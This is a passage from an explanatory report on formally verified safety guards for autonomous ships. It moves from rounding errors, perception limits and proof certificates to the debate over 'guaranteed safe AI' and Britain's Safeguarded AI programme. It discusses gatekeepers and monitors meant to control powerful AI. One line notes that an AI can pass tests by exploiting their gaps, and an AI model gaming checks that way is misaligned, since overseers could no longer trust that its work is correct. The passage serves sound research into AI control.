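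Most safety proofs instead leave out the recognition step and assume a limit on the error in its output. The guard then has to check each action against every situation that fits the measurement. With perfect instruments, the container ship approaching a fixed obstacle at 7 metres per second must start braking 1,010 metres away to stay 500 metres from it. If the measured distance may be wrong by up to 50 metres and the measured speed by up to 0.2 metres per second, the guard must assume a speed of 7.2 metres per second and start braking at a measured distance of 1,090 metres.

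If the distance error is 80 metres, the assumption is false and the theorem no longer applies. The ship would then come at most 30 metres too close, which is harmless. But if the camera misses the obstacle, the guard lets the ship keep going. A limit in metres cannot describe this error, so the proof holds only if the camera never misses an obstacle.

Even a correct limit can leave the guard without a permitted action. If the instruments cannot show whether a ship slightly to port is meeting the own ship head-on or crossing its path, the guard has to allow for both a duty to turn and a duty to hold course, and no action satisfies both. This is one reason Julian and Kochenderfer's treatment of position errors, which covered only collision avoidance, would not carry over directly to the COLREGs.

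Tracking programs usually estimate their own error, but that estimate can also be wrong. The program in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control* uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines noisy measurements with a prediction of the ship's motion. Suppose the filter reports a typical error of 20 metres and a guard allows for three times that, 60 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 0.3 per cent of them exceed 60 metres when the filter's estimate is right, but 13 per cent do when the typical error is really 40 metres.

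*Credibility-Aware Learning and Control* points out that a risk limit based on such an estimate gives no warning when the estimate is unreliable. During training, its method therefore compares the filter's reported errors with the actual ones and gives less weight to experience gained where they disagree. This may produce a better policy, but it does not guarantee a limit on the error at sea, where the true distance between the ships is unknown.

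### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Proofs usually treat the numbers in a controller as exact real numbers, but a computer rounds them. Many neural networks use a format called single precision, which keeps about seven decimal digits. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 equals 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit.

Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to an input between 0 and 1, then subtracts the same number and turns the ship if the result exceeds 0.5. In exact arithmetic, the ship turns for every input above 0.5, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic the result always rounds to 0, so the ship never turns.

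Ordinary trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, so a safety margin is usually enough. If rounding changes the output by at most 0.001, a proof that the exact output never exceeds 2.999 also shows that the computed output never exceeds 3. The engineer must establish this rounding limit for the computer on board, because different processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently.

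A guard can round in the safe direction. To check that a gap is larger than a required distance, for example, it rounds the gap down and the distance up. Rounding can then make it reject a safe action but never accept an unsafe one. Prebet and colleagues mention VeriPhy, a tool that takes models in differential dynamic logic and generates run-time guards with provably correct machine arithmetic.

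Verifiers have bugs too, and some gave wrong answers in VNN-COMP. Proving a large verifier correct would be a major project. A proof certificate makes that unnecessary by recording the reasons for the verifier's result in a form that a much smaller program can check.

The two-neuron network whose output y never exceeds 2 gives a simple example of a certificate. When both neurons are on, y = 2x₁, and x₁ is at most 1. To show that y cannot reach 2.5 here, the verifier records the multiplier 2. The checker multiplies x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 and gets 2x₁ ≤ 2, so y ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. A full certificate contains such multipliers for every case, along with the list of cases, so that the checker can confirm that none is missing. Finding the right cases and multipliers may take hours, but checking them takes only multiplication, addition and comparison. For a large network, the certificate can become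 very long.

An invariant can serve as a certificate too. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan of a British research programme, describes "neural certificates", in which a trained network represents a function like the barrier functions that guards use. An AI system searches for the function, and a small trusted program checks it. The search can use any method, because the checker rejects any function that does not meet the conditions.

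### What a guard removes from the proof

With a guard, the proof no longer has to cover the policy, so the guarantee holds whether the network has 9,000 parameters or 9 billion. It also holds if the network stores past observations or runs on an unreliable processor.

Verifying a small guard instead of a large network still requires computing where the vehicles can go. Krasowski and Althoff keep this computation manageable by examining only the current encounter. The proof also still depends on the model of the vehicles, and a wrong limit on the other ship's acceleration undermines a proof about a small guard as much as one about a large network.

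Perception is the hardest problem, because the guard needs the other ship's position. If a neural network recognises ships in camera images, the guard still depends on a learned system. A second guard around that network would need its own way of detecting ships. Radar can provide an independent check, but the engineer then has to show that camera and radar rarely miss the same ship, and both could miss a small wooden boat in heavy rain.

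### The case for guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from vehicles to general AI systems, which write text, produce software and make plans in many fields. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling AI that is more intelligent than people, because even the most intelligent system cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

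Tegmark and Omohundro propose that an AI must deliver a proof with every program or action, and that a simple checker rejects anything without a valid one, so nobody has to trust the AI. They build on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in 1998 for software that comes with a proof of its own properties. They would extend this to hardware, so that a computer chip would not run a program without a proof and a laboratory machine would not make DNA without one. They expect the most powerful systems in use to be ordinary programs, because neural networks are too messy to verify. The networks would discover the methods, AI would rewrite these as verifiable code, and people would keep control of the specification.

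Dalrymple and colleagues use a broader definition of a guarantee. Their "guaranteed safe AI" includes proofs that a failure is sufficiently unlikely, as well as proofs that it cannot happen. They want developers of powerful AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and argue that tests alone cannot meet them. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports using theory alongside tests, but bridge engineers did this without proving that bridges cannot collapse.

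They also rank specifications by how much safety they would provide, from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything humans might want, in every situation). A hand-written formula for a limited property, such as the crossing rule R3, would be level 3. Avoiding all serious harm would require at least level 6, where people express comprehensive safety properties by hand, which nobody has done.

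To the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers:

- A model can include its own uncertainty. It can, for example, describe a person by a set of possible behaviours and require safety for all of them.
- An AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate models must be possible.
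- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least states them openly.

The third answer is strong, although stating an assumption does not make it true. The second is weaker because a safety proof must cover everything that could go wrong, while a harmful plan needs to work only once and an AI can correct it along the way. An AI's understanding might also take a form that people cannot inspect.

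### The sceptics and the replies to them

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols, never to the physical world. His example is the lander that brought the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they did not prove that the lander would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20 per cent of the failure risk to software.

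Dickson considers the models needed for the most serious AI threats far out of reach. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He also expects many of the threats to arrive before AI can build such models.

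Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues in a 2025 reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that a guarantee needs only an over-approximation, like the disc of another ship's possible positions, rather than an exact simulation. For example, to show that a virus cannot infect people, a program would compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair could help the virus enter. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

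This reply addresses the demand for whole-body simulation, but it replaces the question "is this sequence harmful?" with "can this virus enter a human cell?". A test for entry would not cover sequences inserted directly into a cell's DNA, which Dickson had also mentioned. Ammann acknowledges that her full plan for defence against biological threats is too hard for current technology.

Omohundro narrows the claim further in a comment on Ammann's reply. He says that he and Tegmark never proposed having a machine work out which DNA is safe. Instead, experts would list the permitted sequences, and a verified gatekeeper would block everything else. This design is far more practical, and much closer to a ship's guard. But Dickson's reading was reasonable, because their 2023 paper describes AI that designs biological molecules only if they are "provably safe for humans".

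Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal methods but thinks their advocates claim too much. He says verification tools cannot usefully handle even a small language model with a few billion parameters. This still holds for direct proofs about language models, which have far more parameters and inputs than the generated-image networks in VNN-COMP. He also says a proof that uses real numbers does not apply to a network that uses rounded ones, but this goes too far where a safety margin covers the rounding error.

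A gatekeeper avoids the first objection because it doesn't require looking inside the learned model. Hatfield-Dodds separately objects that this design's world model and specification only shift the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend that effort studying the threats directly. He also doubts that verified programs can compete with machine learning at what it does best.

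Ammann adds a second layer of defence, a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a more cautious controller when they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds, apparently in a comment on her post, says such a monitor would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. But if the guarantee depends on the model being accurate, the monitor is useful because it checks that condition. It must still detect the mismatch in time, and the cautious controller needs a model that is still accurate.

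The two sides are closer on scope than their titles suggest. Ammann says the approach suits fields with well-understood science and no chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and considers it unpromising for chatbots. Dickson expects formal methods to make cars and drones safer, but not to prove that they will never crash. They disagree mainly about how far the well-understood fields can expand, and about whether guarantees in those fields would do much to reduce the danger from advanced AI.

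Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that safety by specification faces fundamental barriers in computation, information and physics. One argument is that when a system tries to verify its own meaning, even simplified versions of the problem are NP-complete. Like the corresponding result for neural networks, this result concerns the hardest cases and need not prevent proofs for systems that engineers design to be easy to verify.

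### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, is funding the largest test of these ideas in this report. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple started it in 2024 to show that advanced AI can do useful work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials while a gatekeeper checks its output. He hoped that success would build agreement to use powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

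The programme has since cancelled a plan to spend £18 million on developing its own specialised AI, and put the money into tools for writing and checking formal models instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought that many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without the programme's help. Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Ammann now directs the programme.

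A second reason for the change, according to her 2026 plan, is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and ends in 2027. It offers money to teams that use AI to build secure software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack the software.

Software is a sensible place to start because computers are built to follow exact rules and models of them match reality more closely. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Energy, transport and medical devices remain targets of the current programme. Until it produces results in those areas, it offers little evidence on whether such guarantees can cover powerful AI acting in the physical world, which is the main dispute.

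### When AI writes the proof

Writing machine-checked proofs used to take so much expert labour that it was impractical for most projects. AI has changed this quickly. Tegmark (2025) reports in *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. On the harder task of writing both a program and a proof that it meets a formal specification, AI succeeded in 82 per cent of cases in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44 per cent in Rust, a general programming language, and 27 per cent in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs.

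The user does not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a program can check it. Tegmark says this program needs only 300 lines. ARIA adds that a proof checker gives AI better feedback than a set of tests, because a program can pass tests by exploiting their gaps, while a proof has to cover all cases.

For the ship, this could remove much of the mathematical work. An AI system might search for an invariant for encounters between two ships and produce a certificate that it is valid. A proof checker would also have rejected Krasowski and Althoff's lemma about crossing and overtaking. Trying to prove that their search for a give-way manoeuvre always succeeds would have shown that the search can return nothing.

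But a proof checker accepts any valid proof, even of a statement like R1, which holds by definition however bad the emergency manoeuvre is. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because every statement follows from them. If a model requires the other ship's top speed to be both below 10 metres per second and above 12, an AI can prove that the ships never collide, and also that they always do. Asking for an example that satisfies all the assumptions exposes the contradiction, but it doesn't expose a false assumption that is consistent with the others.

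Ammann expects the same shift. She writes in her plan that as proof search expands, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people must then examine carefully. She also acknowledges a problem Dickson had raised, that users need good reason to believe a proof describes the system in front of them. A digital fingerprint can show that the ship runs the verified software, but not that the rudder responds as the model predicts.

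AI can help with the model and the specification too. It can draft equations, search recorded voyages for behaviour the model doesn't allow, or construct an encounter in which a formula gives an absurd result, such as assigning no duty to ships on a collision course. But the model's limit on the other ship's acceleration still needs evidence from real ships, and a regulator still has to decide how early a ship must give way.
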